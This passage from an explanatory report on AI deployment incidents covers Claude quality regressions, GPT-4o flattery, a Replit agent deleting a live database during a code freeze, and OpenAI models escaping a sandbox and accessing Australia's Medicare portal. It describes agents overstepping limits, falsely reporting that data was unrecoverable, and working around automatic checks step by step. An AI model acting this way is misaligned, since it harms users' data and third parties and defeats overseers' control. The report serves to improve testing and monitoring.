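Claude also tends to recover from isolated mistakes, so a test that graded only the end result could still pass. The token-selection fault was even harder to diagnose because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it on 26 August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

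Users were right that something was wrong, but their complaints did not point to a cause. Early reports looked like the normal level of complaints, and later ones contradicted each other because each fault produced different symptoms. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when the user had not reported them. The investigators could still work out how much traffic was misrouted on each platform. They could not reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

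### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests after that incident. Seven months later, its tests had again failed to reproduce a decline in quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the decline to three changes to the coding agent.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A slight average decline may matter a great deal to people with the hardest tasks. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", though the complaint could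 reflect any of the three changes.

A change to Claude Code on 26 March was supposed to discard the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automatic test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which doesn't happen when a tester runs tasks back to back. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from the engineers who tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

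The shop could easily make the same omission by running every test conversation without a break, when a real customer may not answer the agent's question until after lunch.

Anthropic later gave the faulty change to two of its models to see whether an automated code review would have caught it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but one known bug isn't enough to estimate how many others Opus 4.7 would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

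The last of the three changes was an instruction to write less, which Anthropic added on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. So a test that could detect the problem was available, but nobody had run it on this change before release. The company would also need about 2,900 runs of each version to detect a fall in success from 80% to 77%, by the formula used earlier.

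Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits the standing instructions, and to gradually release any change that could lower quality. More of its staff will use the exact version the public uses. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

User approval can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after the new version did well in offline tests and a small group of users liked it in a comparison test. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. After the full release, users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after the release. OpenAI later said it had no release test for this kind of flattery. People may like a flattering answer, so a comparison that measures approval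 can favour the worse model. The shop's ratings have the same weakness, since a customer who was overpaid may well leave five stars.

### A deleted database

A company can replace a chatbot that flatters its users with the previous version, but replacing an agent may not undo its actions. Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts applications from plain descriptions. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, tried it in July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he was still positive on balance at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted his live database.

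The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But nothing in the software enforced the freeze, and his test version and live application shared one database, so the agent was able to delete real data.

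He had learned little about that risk from eight days without a deletion. Even if the days were independent and alike, the bound used for clean test runs would rule out only daily deletion rates above 31%.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described how to return to an earlier state, including database changes. Lemkin had seen for himself that the records were missing, but he believed the agent about the recovery and nearly gave up on it. He eventually recovered the data.

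The cause is less certain from public accounts. The popular explanation, that the agent "panicked" after seeing empty query results, appears alongside a confession the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it. Such an explanation may not match the real cause, so the trace would be better evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a post-mortem in a post quoted by NDTV, and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

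Replit responded by separating the test and live databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan, though Lemkin said this mode did not truly enforce a freeze. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation (Replit, 2025). By July 2026, Replit's *Development and production* described an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy. This restriction is stronger than an instruction in capital letters because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions.

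### A model that kept trying

Access restrictions are only as good as the software that enforces them. OpenAI learned this from a general-purpose model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured and that appeared during limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

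Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in, but the new model often looked for a way out. During an internal evaluation, it worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the competition's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its work.

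A test that stopped after 30 minutes would have made the model look well contained. The run was also a success if judged only by its competition score, which is another reason to grade the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo its publication, because competitors had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The publication seems to have done no harm.

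In another run, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When an automatic check blocked it, the model worked around the check through steps that each looked acceptable. The trace made the purpose unusually clear because the model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was avoiding the check, but reviewers can't rely on a model to disclose this.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. Earlier controls had checked each action separately, but a new monitor checks the whole run as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the agent may be evading a limit, it can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

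OpenAI checked these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But one missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low-severity rating fits the outcome better than it fits the harm the command could have done.

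OpenAI does not give counts for this test. The situations came from the failures that had prompted the safeguards, so the result can't show how well the safeguards would catch something new. OpenAI saw no serious evasion in the several weeks between restoring limited access and publishing its account. It does not say when the original incidents happened or how quickly anyone noticed them.

### The Medicare portal

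When OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, it didn't know that another of its models had already entered an Australian government portal without permission. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologises for the access and for how it responded.

*OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that was given the task of researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but when the model had trouble finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards on public products, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online,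 2026). It was in training and evaluation, so by this report's definition it was not in production, but the portal was a live public service.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
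| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident | 97 |

After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company searched billions of old training and evaluation runs for other affected organisations. It found the Medicare breach through this search, not through an alarm. The government's systems had not detected the breach either. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

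More than half of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew, and real-time monitoring could have shortened that delay. Better monitoring would not have shortened the other 29 days, when OpenAI knew but the agency did not. The email then went to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

OpenAI could reconstruct the access eight weeks later only because it had kept the records. If the shop deleted its traces after 30 days or kept only a random 1% of them, a similar search would very probably find nothing. Even with the records, OpenAI had to revise its first findings. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but by the end of the month it said the model had retrieved some. Its review found no access to individual patients' records.

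OpenAI has since restricted network access from its training environments and begun monitoring tests in real time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that an alarm now sounds when a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that this had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. If the 48 hours began with the access, that is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case reported by the company.

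### How long the failures lasted

Each delay below starts when the fault or action began.

| Incident | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude misrouting, 2025 | User complaints | About three weeks to an investigation, 30 days to the first fix |
| Claude corrupted text, 2025 | Investigation of user complaints | 8 days to a rollback |
| Claude Code, lower effort, 2026 | User complaints | 34 days to a reversal |
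| Claude Code, discarded reasoning, 2026 | User complaints | 15 days to a fix |
| Claude Code, instruction to write less, 2026 | User complaints, then broader tests | 4 days to a reversal |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | User complaints | 3 days to the start of withdrawal |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | The user found his data missing | Probably a day or less to discovery |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Monitoring of limited internal use | Not published |
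| Medicare portal, 2026 | Search of old runs | 54 days to discovery, 83 days to notification |

The delays end at different points, so they are not strictly comparable. But failures that interrupted someone's work tended to surface sooner than the Medicare access, which had no unhappy user to report it. The model may even have returned a useful answer. The shop's wrong refund is more like the Medicare case in this respect, because the agent tells the customer that everything is in order.

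A frequent failure also costs more the longer it goes undetected. If a new release doubles the shop's wrong refunds from 10 to 20 a day, at $26 each, the extra loss is about $1,000 after four days and about $14,000 after 54. A single deletion does its damage at once, so finding it quickly mainly helps with recovery. If an action can't be undone, the shop needs to check it before it runs.

### One case proves a possibility

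A single well-documented case shows that a failure can happen and that a particular set of checks did not stop it. The shop doesn't need to know how common Anthropic's idle-session bug is before adding a test with an hour's pause, or how often agents delete data before separating its test database from the live one.

It is harder to show that another check would have prevented the failure. After an incident, investigators know where to look, so almost any failure seems easy to test for. Anthropic's engineers came close to showing it for the instruction to write less, because they ran broader tests with and without the instruction and saw the drop. OpenAI's evidence for its new monitor is weaker because it comes from replaying known failures, and OpenAI did not publish the counts.

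Case reports can't give a failure rate either, because they rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the Replit deletion as one incident, but calculating a rate from its entries would require knowing how many times people have used such agents.

Even knowing the number of runs may not help much. OpenAI searched billions of runs and named four affected Australian agencies. The company says that attempts to get past access controls at one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed and that the downloaded material appears to have been public. Dividing four by several billion would give a tiny rate that leaves out organisations in other countries and anything the search missed. Most of the runs may also have given the model no reason to try a restricted system. The useful rate for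 the shop is how often an agent breaks a limit that blocks it from finishing a task.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had also searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, Infobae reports. With 300 million independent records, the earlier bound would rule out rates above one in 100 million, provided the search would have recognised every case.

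### Which failures become public

In most of these cases, outsiders knew about the problem before the company published its account. Claude's users had complained for weeks, Lemkin had posted about his database, and Albanese had announced the Medicare access days before OpenAI's apology. OpenAI appears to have had more choice about whether to describe its long-running model's failures, although one of them was already public on GitHub.

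Companies have the strongest reason to explain failures that outsiders can see. Customers rarely notice a quiet failure in an internal agent, and a small firm may fix one without publishing anything about it. A list of published incidents will therefore overrepresent visible failures at well-known companies and include too few quiet ones, such as overpaid refunds. It can also make a candid company look worse than a secretive one. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems, but the number of disclosures depends on how hard each company searched as well as on how its agents behaved.

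Mandatory reporting would leave less to the companies' discretion. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted the recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare incident, including compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that there were 18 recommendations. Infobae reports that the government's statement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model counts as out of control. Without a definition, two companies could count the same behaviour differently. Companies also can't report failures they never detect.

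### Failures that tests did catch

The published cases make testing look worse than it is because they include only failures that tests did not stop. When a test catches a fault and developers fix it before release, there is no incident to report.

Here are two invented companies with the same public record.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions built in a year | 100 | 6 |
| Stopped by tests before release | 95 | 1 |
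| Released and later found in use | 5 | 5 |
| Share stopped by tests | 95% | 17% |

An outsider sees five incidents at each company and can't tell that A builds many more faulty versions but has far more effective tests.

A failure caught in testing may occasionally become public. Știrile ProTV reports that OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Australian incidents came to light. If internal tests raised those concerns, the tests worked as intended. The press was already watching OpenAI closely by then, so the caught failures that become public are probably unrepresentative.

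The shop can keep a record that outsiders lack of what found each faulty change to its agent, when, and how many customers the change had reached. If tests stop 18 faulty changes in a year and two more turn up in production, the tests caught at most 90%. Undiscovered faults would lower that figure, so the shop should recalculate it after the accountants close the year's books.
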